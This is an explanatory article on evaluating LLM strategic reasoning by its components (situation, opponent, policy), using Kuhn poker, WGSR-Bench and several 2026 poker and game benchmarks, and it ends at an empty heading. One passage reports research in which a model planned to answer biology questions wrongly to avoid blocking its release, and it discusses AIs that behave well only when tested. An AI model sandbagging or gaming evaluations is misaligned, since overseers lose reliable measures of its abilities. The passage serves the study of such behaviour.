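# Testing the components of strategic reasoning in language models separately

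## Strategic reasoning and its three components

Strategic reasoning is choosing what to do when the result also depends on what other agents choose. Chess players, auction bidders and firms setting prices against rivals all do it. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face this problem when they negotiate, trade or play games. The usual test is to have them play and count their wins. A newer approach divides the ability into components, chiefly understanding the situation, modelling the opponent and forming a strategy, and tests each one separately.

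Researchers define strategic reasoning in slightly different ways. In *LLM as a Mastermind*, a survey of the field, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024) define it as the ability to anticipate and influence the actions of others, whether in competition or in cooperation. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as "predicting and adapting to" the actions of others. The survey's definition is broader because it includes bluffing, which aims to change what the other player does as well as predict it.

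### A three-card poker game

In 1950, the mathematician Harold Kuhn devised a form of poker that is small enough to solve completely and can illustrate most of the terms this subject needs. The deck has a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put one chip into the pot and take one card, and the third card stays face down. Player one may check (bet nothing) or bet one chip. If player one bets, player two either calls by matching the chip or folds and gives up the pot. If player one checks, player two may check or bet one chip, and player one must call or fold after a bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

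The *state* of the game is everything true of it at a given moment, which here means who holds which card and how the betting has gone. Neither player sees the whole state, because the other player's card is *hidden information*. A *policy* (game theorists more often say "strategy") is a rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, in each situation a player can face. Player two can face six such situations, one for each card after a check and one for each card after a bet, so six probabilities fully describe player two's policy.

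Suppose that player two holds the Queen and player one bets. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips if player one has the Jack and loses two if player one has the King. If *p* is the probability that player one has the Jack, calling yields 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2 chips on average, which is better than the −1 from folding when *p* is above one quarter.

Going by the deck alone, *p* is one half. But player one has just bet, and people don't bet all their cards equally often. Say that player one bets every King and a share *b* of the Jacks. Then *p* = *b*/(1 + *b*), and the right move with the Queen depends on *b*:

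| Share of Jacks that player one bets | Chance that the bettor has the Jack | Average result of calling | Average result of folding | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2 | −1 | Fold |
| One third | 1/4 | −1 | −1 | Either |
| One half | 1/3 | −2/3 | −1 | Call |
| All | 1/2 | 0 | −1 | Call |

The *best response* to an opponent's policy is the policy with the highest payoff against it. For example, the best response includes folding the Queen to a bet from a player who never bluffs, and calling a bet from one who bets every Jack. *Regret* is the payoff lost by choosing an action instead of the best one available. Making the wrong choice with the Queen against either of these players has an average regret of one chip. In *Game Theory*, a set of university slides, Nebel and Mattmüller calculate regret after each round, once the player can see how much higher the payoff from another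 move would have been. They also describe a learning rule in which each player adds up the past regrets for each move and plays moves in proportion to their totals. If both players follow this rule in a zero-sum game (one where one player's gain is the other's loss), the average of their policies approaches an equilibrium.

An *equilibrium* is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Kuhn poker has infinitely many equilibria, and the second row of the table shows a policy from one of them. In this equilibrium, player one bets with every King and a third of its Jacks, so player two does equally well on average by calling or folding with a Queen. Player two calls with a third of its Queens, so player one does equally well on average by betting or checking with a Jack. Going first is a slight disadvantage, as player one loses an average of 1/18 of a chip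 per hand at equilibrium.

Now suppose player two folds every Queen to a bet and otherwise plays as before. Player one's best response is to bluff with every Jack. Half the time player two holds a King and the bluff loses two chips, and half the time player two folds a Queen and the bluff wins one. The average is −1/2, compared with −1 for checking. Player one holds the Jack in a third of hands, so it gains 1/6 of a chip per hand over the equilibrium result. That gain is the *exploitability* of player two's policy, meaning how much more than the equilibrium result a best-responding opponent can win against it. The best response also includes checking the King, since player two will no longer call a bet with a Queen. If player one keeps to the equilibrium policy instead, it still loses 1/18 of a chip per hand, because its bluffs win more than before, its Kings win less, and the two changes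 cancel exactly.

There are two different ways to play well. One is to follow an equilibrium policy, which requires no knowledge of the opponent. Cepheus, a program that a group at the University of Alberta introduced in 2015, plays a two-player form of Texas hold'em this way, and a perfect counter-strategy would win only about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per game against it. The other way is to identify and exploit the opponent's mistakes, which can win more but requires a model of the opponent.

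### From observations to a policy

The decision with the Queen has the shape of a short chain, and most component tests follow it in some form:

1. From its observations, the player estimates the state: its own card, the size of the pot, the cards that the other player might hold.
2. From the opponent's past actions, it builds an opponent model, which in the example is an estimate of *b*.
3. From the state estimate and the opponent model together, it forms a policy, which in the example is to call if *p* is above one quarter.

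A player that wrongly folds the Queen may have misread its card, misjudged how often the other player bluffs, or got both right and made an arithmetic error. The fold looks the same in all three cases, which is the main reason for testing the steps separately.

The steps in this chain overlap, though. Player two cannot see player one's card and has to infer it from the bet, but the bet is evidence about the card only if player two has a view of how player one bets. An estimate of the hidden part of the state therefore already contains an opponent model. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, divide the chain differently, for this reason or a similar one. They treat both the opponent's hidden card and the opponent's strategy as objects of *belief*. In game theory, a belief is a probability distribution over the things a player cannot observe, and it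 has to contain enough to choose the best action. Their chain has two links instead of three steps, one from observations to beliefs and one from beliefs to actions. The second link has an exact form in the simplest games they use. The best response to a belief is the action with the highest average payoff when the opponent's action follows the probabilities in the belief.

Other papers divide strategic reasoning differently. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman, 2023) uses states, values (what the outcomes are worth to the players) and beliefs. Its aim was to improve play rather than test it. After a model was shown worked examples of reasoning about each component, it applied the method to new games almost perfectly. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides game-playing systems into memory, reasoning,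 and an interface for perception and action. It doesn't list an opponent model separately, although it names opponent-aware planning as the central challenge of strategy games. Dividing strategic reasoning into situation, opponent and policy is thus one reasonable choice among several, and nobody derived it from measurements.

### WGSR-Bench

The benchmark that follows the three steps most literally appeared in June 2025. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *WGSR-Bench*, a team at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, call their scheme S-POE, in which P stands for policy generation, O for opponent risk assessment and E for environmental situational awareness. (The letters run backwards along the chain.) A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a common way of scoring the answers, and this one has 1,208:

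| Component | Questions | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | 424 | Terrain, units, their positions, who has the advantage |
| Opponent | 420 | Attitude to risk, preference for early or late rewards |
| Policy | 364 | What to do, in four types of game |

All the questions come from wargames, simulated battles in which each side commands units on a map. They draw on a database of more than 400,000 replays from MiaoSuan, an online platform for such games. Tens of thousands of people from over 7,000 organisations played these games, along with more than 1,000 AI programs. The replays cover 225 scenarios, in which each side starts with 3 to 30 units. The longest runs to 2,880 steps, whereas a hand of Kuhn poker takes at most three decisions.

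Yin and colleagues criticized earlier benchmarks for looking only at the end result of play, because strategic reasoning combines several component abilities and a single result doesn't show how well a model does at each one. They also considered the classic exercises of game theory too simple, and objected that researchers who used a rich game such as StarCraft, a video game of war and economy, scored little beyond the strategy and who won.

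The complaint that benchmarks score only end results is fair in general but overstated. The survey by Zhang and colleagues, which Yin and colleagues cite for the claim that strategic reasoning has several parts, lists tests that already scored parts of the process. One of them, MAgIC, measured how accurately a model analysed its opponents' moves, yet Yin and colleagues count it among the benchmarks that fall short. The survey is also thin support for the claim that strategic reasoning has several parts. Zhang and colleagues picked a handful of cognitive skills as representative and rated how much each type of reasoning needs them, which is an argument from plausibility. WGSR-Bench is new in having a separate set of questions for each of the three components, all drawn from one complex game.

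The complaint about simplicity overlooks that the right answer is easier to establish in a simple game. In Kuhn poker, a few lines of arithmetic settle whether player two should call. No comparable calculation is available for a wargame with hundreds of possible actions at each step, and a replay records what somebody did, which may not have been the best move. Richer games are more realistic, but they leave us less certain of the right answer, especially for questions about policy.

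Yin and colleagues recruited about 150 volunteers for comparison with the models, from beginners with some basic game theory to national-level players and instructors in military strategy. They report results for four image-reading models on the situation questions (two versions of Qwen-VL, GLM-4V and Doubao), for DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 on the opponent questions, and for GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen 2.5 VL on the policy questions. No model appears under the same name in more than one of the three lists. The benchmark can in principle show that a model does well on situation questions and badly on opponent questions, but the published results include no such comparison for any single model. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores describe systems that their makers have since replaced several times.

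### Where the scheme comes from

The idea that awareness of a situation is a separate ability comes from research on pilots and other people who operate complex machines. The best-known version, which the American engineer Mica Endsley proposed in 1995, has three levels. *Perception* is noticing the relevant elements, *comprehension* is grasping what they mean together, and *projection* is foreseeing how they will develop. In the poker example, player two perceives a Queen and a bet, comprehends that the Queen beats only one of the two cards the bettor might hold, and projects that a call will end the hand with both cards face up.

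Yin and colleagues' situation questions progress through levels similar to Endsley's, though they don't cite Endsley. The questions move from recognising units to working out how they relate to judging the position as a whole. The highest level differs somewhat, because Endsley's is projection and theirs is a general assessment of the battle, including threats and the struggle for key points. A good score at that level therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model can predict what happens next.

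They do name another predecessor, the observe-orient-decide-act loop. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed it from his thinking about air combat. A pilot observes the situation, makes sense of it, decides what to do, acts, and then starts again with the new situation. Yin and colleagues designed a wargame-playing program around this loop, in which analyses of the situation and the adversary inform the choice of policy, but they had not yet connected the three modules when they published.

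Researchers have also studied opponent modelling in game-playing programs, including ones that play Kuhn poker. *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, a 2005 conference paper by Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, attributes the uncertainty in poker to the shuffled deck and to an adversary whose strategy is unknown. This is nearly the same as S-POE's distinction between situation and opponent. The paper calls the equilibrium solution "pessimistic" because it does not exploit the particular weaknesses of human players. Exploiting them is difficult because a match against a person lasts a few hundred hands at most, so a program has to learn its opponent's habits from very little evidence. A language model that meets a new opponent in a short game has the same problem.

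### Another meaning of situational awareness

In AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, "situational awareness" usually refers instead to what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, separate how much an AI system understands about its training, evaluation and deployment from how well a running copy can tell what situation it is in, above all whether it is in a test or in real use. They worry that a system with this knowledge could behave well only while someone is checking, or could underperform on purpose to hide what it can do. In their example, Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 read that high marks in biology would prevent its release and planned to get some answers wrong. It then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of its ethics, and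 gave the correct answers.

Recognizing a test is a different ability from reading a game. A model could place every unit on a wargame map correctly without recognizing that the map is part of a test, or recognize the test and still misjudge who is winning the battle. The two abilities overlap when the evaluation is treated as a game, as Kovařík and colleagues do. Their game is between an evaluator and a possibly misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from those its makers intended. The hidden part of the game's state is whether the current move belongs to the test or to deployment, and an AI that cannot tell has to follow the same policy in both.

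## What win rates and chip totals leave out

Most public rankings of language models at games use an *end-to-end score*, which is based only on the result of play, such as a win rate or the number of chips won. Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle run one such ranking, Game Arena. It started with chess, and in February 2026 they added poker and Werewolf, a party game of hidden identities. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led both the chess and Werewolf leaderboards at that point. Such a ranking helps people choose a model for its results, but developers can't use it to find out what the losing models did wrong.

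### Equal scores from different faults

Suppose that a move succeeds only if the player reads the situation correctly, models the opponent correctly and forms a good policy from the two. Here are two invented agents, with their chances of getting each step right:

| Agent | Situation | Opponent | Policy | Move succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 51.3% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51.3% |

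The last column is the product of the other three, for example 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.513. Both agents have the same success rate, so playing more games would not distinguish them, but they need different improvements. Reading every situation perfectly would raise agent A's success rate only to 54%, but agent B's to 85.5%. Perfect opponent modelling would raise A's rate to 85.5% and B's to 54%.

Multiplying the three chances assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the others. This is probably false for real players, because a confusing position can make every step harder. With the same three chances, agent A's success rate could be as low as 45%, if it never fails at more than one step on the same move, or as high as 60%, if it fails at the other steps only on moves where it has also misjudged the opponent.

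The example is also too strict because it assumes that every mistake leads to a wrong action. In Kuhn poker, suppose player two believes that the opponent bluffs with half of their Jacks, when the opponent actually bluffs with all of them. This belief is inaccurate, but it still leads player two to call with the Queen, which is correct. An end-to-end score counts this as a success.

### Noise and luck

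A win rate is an estimate from a limited number of games. Its *standard error*, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a player who wins each of *n* independent games with probability *p*. If the players are equally good, *p* is 0.5, and the standard error is 5 percentage points after 100 games and 1 point after 2,500. A model that wins 55 games out of 100 may therefore be no better than its opponent. Halving the error requires four times as many games, which can be expensive. In one poker benchmark, 5,000 hands with GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting cost $1,915 and took 636 hours of running time.

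Chip totals can be noisier than win rates, because a few large pots can outweigh hundreds of small ones, and who wins them depends heavily on the deal. AIVAT, a method from members of the group that built Cepheus, reduces this noise by estimating the effect of each piece of luck on the total and subtracting it.

In Kuhn poker, for example, at the equilibrium in the previous section, player one wins an average of 7/6 chips with a King, loses 1/3 of a chip with a Queen and loses one chip with a Jack, for an overall average of −1/18. A King is worth 11/9 of a chip more than a random card, so the correction subtracts 11/9 from player one's result after a King. It adds 5/18 after a Queen and 17/18 after a Jack. These amounts add up to zero and the three cards are equally likely, so the long-run average stays the same while individual results vary less. AIVAT makes similar corrections for cards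 that appear later and for the random choices of any player whose policy the evaluator knows. The estimates of value don't have to be exact, since the corrections average zero either way, but better estimates remove more of the noise.

The benchmark with the $1,915 bill, *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), uses AIVAT. It had language models play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium. (GTO stands for "game theory optimal", poker's term for equilibrium play.) AIVAT cut the standard deviation of the results to about a third, so a tenth as many hands gave the same precision. After the correction, the best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, and GPT-4, from 2023, lost 136. An agent that folded at every opportunity lost about 65. These results date from March 2026 and don't cover models released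 later that year.

A luck-adjusted score is more precise than a raw one, but it is still a single number. Provost and colleagues found one cause of the losses only by reading the models' *reasoning traces*, the text in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by mistaking two cards of the same suit for cards of different suits or the reverse, and carried the error through the rest of the hand. The score doesn't distinguish this failure to understand the situation from a bad bluff. The researchers think such errors explain some, but not all, of the gap between the models and GTO Wizard AI.

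Some mistakes don't lower the score. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, although anyone who noticed the habit could win every round. A Kuhn poker player who folds every Queen to a bet also loses nothing against the equilibrium policy. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so the benchmark detects moves that lose chips against near-perfect play but not moves that a model makes too often or too rarely. Provost and colleagues suspect that the models make many mistakes of the second kind, because they vary their play much less than an equilibrium policy would, which makes them predictable.

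### The opponent and the side

An end-to-end score also depends on the opponent and on which side the model plays. Yin and colleagues criticize such scores but report only win rates for their own wargame agent. The agent runs on a Zhipu model and played against two demonstration programs, one red and one blue, in 16 scenarios. In one scenario it won none of its games against red and all of its games against blue, for an average of 0.50 in the results table. An agent that won half its games against each would have the same average. Over all 16 scenarios, the agent won about 19% of its games against red and 63% against blue.

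The cause of this difference is unclear. An agent facing red presumably commands blue, so its side changed along with its opponent, and either a stronger opponent or a worse starting position could explain the losses. Every win rate is a multiple of 0.1, which suggests about ten games per pairing and a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. The agent plans with hand-written rules, so some of the defeats may be due to the rules rather than the language model. Yin and colleagues conclude that language models are at an early stage in strategic reasoning, which may have been true of the models they used, but these win rates are weak evidence for it.

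One way to get more out of a game is to record how a player won. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, do this in STAR, a benchmark in which two models command identical armies on a hexagonal map and see only what their own units can see. In addition to the win rate, they calculate an *Elo rating*, the system used in chess, in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. A second version of the rating multiplies each change by

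1 + *αU* + *βT*

where *U* is the share of units that survive, *T* is the share of the maximum game length left at the end, and *α* and *β* set how much each one counts. Under this version, a quick win with few losses earns more than a slow and costly one.

In turn-based games with unlimited time to think, the win rate, the ordinary Elo rating and the weighted Elo rating all rank the 14 models in the same order, though the weighted rating spreads them further apart. Li and colleagues found that models that reason at length did best in these games but often lost to faster models in real time. Because the two modes differ in time pressure, this comparison shows that slowness is one cause of defeat. The number of surviving units and the speed of victory don't reveal causes, since a model could lose half its army by misreading the map, misjudging the enemy or planning badly.

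### Chips and skill scores in Poker Arena

Singla, Garg and Singh (2026), in *Poker Arena*, compare an end-to-end score directly with a set of skill scores. Seven models played 50 tournaments of no-limit Texas hold'em at the same table, with 20 hands in each tournament and 1,000 chips per player at the start. From the record of 9,115 actions and the models' reasoning, the researchers computed nine scores between 0 and 1, which they call axes:

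| Axis | Source | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Bet sizing | Actions | Bet sizes distributed as in near-equilibrium play |
| Composure | Actions | Playing the same way after a painful loss as before it |
| Adaptability | Actions | Results that improve over a session, and a style that changes |
| Strategic mixing | Actions | Varied actions in the same betting round and seat |
| Positional awareness | Actions | Entering more pots from later seats, at near-equilibrium rates |
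| Prediction accuracy | Word patterns in the reasoning | Naming its own hand and its chance of winning correctly, and discussing the range of hands a player may hold |
| Factual accuracy | Word patterns in the reasoning | Correct hands, odds and possible draws, and no invented cards |
| Bluffing | Actions and one LLM judge | Bluffs that work, suit the cards on the table and are deliberate |
| Opponent reading | Actions and three LLM judges | Playing differently against different opponents, and citing specific habits of theirs |

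An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores another model's output. To score bluffing, the judge reads the player's reasoning and decides whether the player had identified its hand as weak.

Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips by a wide margin, and it did rank only fifth of seven on the mean of the nine axes:

| Model | Chips won or lost | Place by chips | Place by mean of axes |
|---|---|---|---|
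| Claude Opus 4.6 | +15,730 | 1 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | +3,705 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −937 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −1,060 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2,095 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen3-max | −2,785 | 6 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −12,558 | 7 | 7 |

Singla and colleagues conclude that ordinary leaderboards misrank the models, but that follows only if the mean of the axes is the truer ranking, which is doubtful for several reasons. The differences between the models' means are small. Claude's mean is 0.575 and Grok's is 0.614, and their 95% confidence intervals mostly overlap (0.485 to 0.663 for Claude, 0.528 to 0.701 for Grok). The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.571 between the leaderboard ranking and the ranking by mean, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but the correlation calculated from its printed ranks is 0.50. With seven models, neither figure would be statistically significant.

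The equal weighting is also hard to defend. Singla and colleagues don't show that the nine axes matter equally to good poker, and some are doubtful measures of skill. A player who folds every hand gets a perfect score for composure. The mixing axis groups decisions by betting round and seat but not by the cards held, so a player who always raises with good cards and folds bad ones will appear to vary its actions, even though it is completely predictable. Correctly naming one's own hand counts twice, under both prediction accuracy and factual accuracy.

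Equal weights don't give the axes equal influence on the ranking. All seven models score within 0.024 of each other on composure and on adaptability, so these two axes hardly affect the order, while bluffing is one of the axes on which the models differ most. Grok leads on bluffing with a score of 0.83, but that score is based on six attempted bluffs, and the scoring rules require at least 20 for a reliable result. The judge was GPT-5.4 mini, a close relative of one of the contestants, although the paper describes the judge as coming from outside their families. Grok's mean score is 0.038 higher than Claude's, and a difference of about 0.34 on bluffing alone could account for that lead. Weights based on how well each axis predicts winnings might be better, but seven models are too few to estimate nine weights.

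The chip totals also have problems. Seven of the 50 tournaments brought in 77% of Claude's winnings, and in its median tournament it won 75 chips, against 55 for Grok. Claude's lead is probably not just luck, since only its 95% interval for total winnings lies entirely above zero (from 6,720 to 26,351). But the interval is wide, and the four models from DeepSeek to Qwen are effectively tied. Singla and colleagues attribute Claude's success to an even profile with no serious weakness, but three of the other six models have a smaller spread of scores across the axes. An appendix to the paper gives a different explanation, the high variance of poker.

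Some of these models performed quite differently in other competitions. Kimi K2 Thinking, last in Poker Arena, won every turn-based match in STAR, where it didn't face Claude, Grok, Gemini or GPT-5.4. Grok 4 came second in Poker Arena but lost 60 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI, about as many as the agent that always folded. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost half as much to the same program, yet finished three places below Grok in Poker Arena. Chance may explain part of this, along with differences in the game, the number of players and the opponents.

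### Fifty generated games

A much larger tournament reduces several of these problems. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that generates new two-player betting games with hidden cards, so the models can't have memorised how to play them. The program randomly combines decks, betting rounds, auctions, chances to look at cards and special conditions, then writes a rulebook in English. Automatic checks reject games that run too long, contain rules that almost never apply, or heavily favour one seat when both players choose at random. Of 12,351 candidates, 2,000 passed, and the researchers picked 50 that differ from each other as much as possible.

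One of the games uses eight cards, from 10 to King in two suits. Each player gets three cards and ten chips, and puts three chips into the pot. Some hands secretly entitle a player to look at one of the opponent's cards. Between two rounds of betting, each player may risk a chip to look at another card, and then both players draw one. If either player has a pair, both choose at the same time between "Press", "Hold" and "Bluff". A player's final score is the sum of their card ranks, plus three points for a pair of Jacks and minus three for each King. A model that knows poker well will recognise the elements of the game, but it has to work out for itself how to play this combination.

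Nine models played in April and May 2026, and three newer ones joined in September. They played 40,412 matches of a single deal each. The matches came in pairs with the same random seed and the players' seats swapped, so that neither a good seat nor a lucky deal would favour one model. The models kept no memory from one deal to the next and didn't know whom they were playing.

Shadarevian and colleagues then estimated a strength for each model, choosing the values so that the difference between two models' strengths best predicts the margin between them. The margin is one player's gain minus the other's, so a player who takes three chips from an opponent has a margin of six.

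| Model | Strength (chips per game) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
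| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The leaderboard's broad groups are reliable. When the researchers recalculated the leaderboard from 12 games picked at random, the result typically had a correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking. Rankings within a group are less certain, especially for the September models, which each played only three to five opponents. GPT-6 Astra may or may not be better than the three models below it.

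A single strength score per model still doesn't show how much the models' standing changes from game to game. Shadarevian and colleagues split the variation in results into a part that depends on the model alone and a part that depends on the combination of model and game. After they corrected for noise, the second part was about a third as large as the first (a ratio of 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.54). Without the correction, the ratio would have been 0.62. Much of the first part comes from Llama 3.3, which is far weaker than the other models. Leaving it out raises the corrected ratio to 0.65, but widens the interval to 0.14 to 1.31. Among models of roughly similar strength, the choice of games could therefore matter nearly as much as the choice of model, or hardly at all. The researchers also measured five properties of each game to find out what makes a game suit one model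 more than another. These measurements bear on whether the components are separate abilities.

The ranking also depends on how success is measured. When Shadarevian and colleagues ranked the models by wins instead of chips, using the same matches, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.77. They can differ because a player who wins one chip in each of eight deals and loses six in each of two others has won 80% of the deals but is four chips down. The researchers had told the models to win as many chips as they could, so chips are the fairer measure here. A ranking by wins would penalise a model for folding weak hands at a small loss and waiting for a large pot, even when that was the best way to win chips.

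## Testing whether a model understands the situation

One of the oldest tests of situational awareness alone is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed for fighter pilots in the late 1980s. While a pilot flies a simulated mission, the experimenter freezes the simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays and asks about the situation at that instant. The questions cover Endsley's three levels of situational awareness, for example where the enemy aircraft are, which of them is the greatest threat and where it will be in a minute. The simulator's records supply most of the correct answers, and an expert who can see everything supplies the rest. A pilot's answer counts as correct if it falls within a set margin, such as 10 miles per hour for ground speed.

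Several of the rules exist to avoid giving the pilot hints. The simulation freezes at random times so that the pilot can't prepare, and the experimenter draws the questions at random from a list covering everything the pilot ought to know. If the questions covered only what mattered most at that moment, they could show the pilot where to look when the simulation resumed.

Stopping a task might also change how people perform it. Endsley tested this with six former military pilots, who flew 90 simulated missions in total. Neither the freezes nor the expectation of a freeze made a significant difference to how many aircraft they shot down or lost. But six pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect, and at least one later study by other researchers found that the interruptions harmed performance.

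### How well the scores predict performance

Researchers disagree about how closely situational awareness is related to performance. Bakdash and five colleagues (2021) pooled 678 results from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation with performance was 0.26, and the plausible range for a single result was −0.15 to 0.60. Awareness therefore accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance, based on the square of the average correlation.

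Endsley's 2019 review found a much higher average of 0.46 for SAGAT. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, traced the difference to her method, which left out every result that was not at least close to statistical significance. When they included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers, the average across all measures fell from 0.46 to 0.29. The typical study had only 24 participants. At that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to count as significant on the test Endsley used, so if the true value is 0.29, every significant result overstates it.

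Newer reviews haven't settled the question. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 265 results from 87 studies and again found a moderate positive relationship between situation awareness and performance. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, found more evidence for the validity of SAGAT than for most other measures, but also complaints that it is awkward to use.

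Understanding the situation can be important even when it correlates only weakly with success. Agent A, from the invented example in the previous section, reads 95% of situations correctly and cannot make a successful move when it misreads one. Yet across its moves, the correlation between reading the situation correctly and succeeding is only 0.24, because most of its failures have other causes. For agent B, which reads 60% of situations correctly, the correlation is 0.84. The same thing can happen in studies of people, which often compare individuals rather than single decisions. If nearly everyone understands the situation, differences in understanding can't explain much about who does well.

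Some researchers also doubt whether SAGAT measures awareness at all. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (de Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018) lists six problems with freezing a task to ask questions. For example, people forget details while they are answering, and an experienced driver changes gear without being able to report much about it. People also rely on their instruments to hold information for them, so blanking the screen removes part of what they use to understand the situation. SAGAT may also partly measure general mental ability. In a study of 89 people that the paper cites, SAGAT scores added too little to the prediction of air traffic control performance beyond what ordinary cognitive tests provided.

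De Winter and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 86 people watched six dials and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank and they wrote down the state of the dials. The accuracy of these answers correlated only weakly with how many crossings they caught. The share of crossings during which a person looked at the right dial correlated much more strongly, at 0.78 across individuals, but it's hard to notice a pointer crossing a line without looking at it. The task also gave participants no reason to remember the dials. The experiment shows that a memory test can miss what matters in a monitoring task, but not that SAGAT fails in general.

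Some of these problems disappear with a language model. An experimenter can copy the conversation at any point and ask the questions in the copy, so the original game continues undisturbed. The text of the game also stays available while the model answers. But a question can still prompt the model to work out something it would have ignored while playing. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can understand the situation when asked, but not that it did so before choosing its move.

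### Questions about a battlefield

The situation questions in WGSR-Bench form a part called MM-SA-Bench, short for Multimodal Situational Awareness Benchmark. They differ from SAGAT in that the model isn't playing and doesn't have to remember anything. It receives a multiple-choice question about a scene from a recorded wargame, which it has to read from an image. Yin and colleagues gave the same test to people from military academies and strategy gaming communities. The results, in percent, were:

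| Category | Humans | Doubao-v1 | Qwen-VL-Max | GLM-4V | Qwen-VL-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain and conditions | 72.1 | 57.9 | 43.8 | 23.3 | 45.4 |
| Identifying units | 81.9 | 59.3 | 65.3 | 27.8 | 45.4 |
| Positions of units relative to each other | 80.1 | 71.3 | 43.7 | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Positions of units relative to key points | 80.9 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 15.0 | 23.7 |
| Comparing the two forces | 78.5 | 62.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 20.8 |
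| Overall assessment of the battle | 85.9 | 29.2 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 8.3 |
| Mean of the six categories | 79.9 | 58.2 | 44.0 | 27.0 | 26.4 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the models are reasonably good at concrete spatial judgements and bad at abstract ones. The claim about concrete judgements holds mainly for Doubao-v1, which came within 12 percentage points of the human score both on positions relative to key points and on positions relative to other units. Qwen-VL-Max matched Doubao-v1 on the first kind but scored only 43.7% on the second, and the other two models scored below 30% on both.

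The second half rests on the overall assessment questions, where people scored 85.9% and the best model 37.5%. Yin and colleagues treat this gap of 48.4 points as evidence of a fundamental limitation, and they recommend adding specialised modules that combine information from several sources. They don't say how many questions the category contains. All four model scores are multiples of 1/24 after rounding (2, 3, 7 and 9 out of 24), which suggests about 24 questions, though 48 or 72 would fit as well.

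If there were 24 questions, GLM-4V got nine right, and the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 21% to 57%. Even the top of this range is far below the human score, so the finding that people did better than these models is still well supported. The order of the models is much less certain, because GLM-4V beat Doubao-v1 by two questions and Doubao-v1's interval, about 15% to 49%, overlaps most of GLM-4V's. With 72 questions and the same accuracy, GLM-4V's interval would narrow to between 27% and 49%.

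GLM-4V's score could be the result of guessing. Yin and colleagues don't give the number of answer options, but if there were four, a model that guessed at random would get at least nine of 24 questions right about 12% of the time, and at least one of four such models would do so about 40% of the time. Qwen-VL-Plus scored lower than random guessing among four options usually would. Perhaps there were more options, the wrong ones were unusually tempting, or the model often replied in a form that the scoring didn't accept.

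GLM-4V's other results also make its lead suspicious. It scored lowest of the four models on terrain, on identifying units and on positions relative to key points, yet highest on the overall assessment of who is winning, which is supposed to build on all three. Either the difference is noise, or some of the questions can be answered without reading the map properly.

The small overall assessment category also has a large effect on the final ranking, because the overall score is an unweighted average of the six categories. With 24 questions, it would make up about 6% of the 424 questions but nearly 17% of the score. GLM-4V is in third place only because of this category. Across the other five, it averages 24.9%, compared with 30.0% for Qwen-VL-Plus.

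### Separating vision, rules and inference

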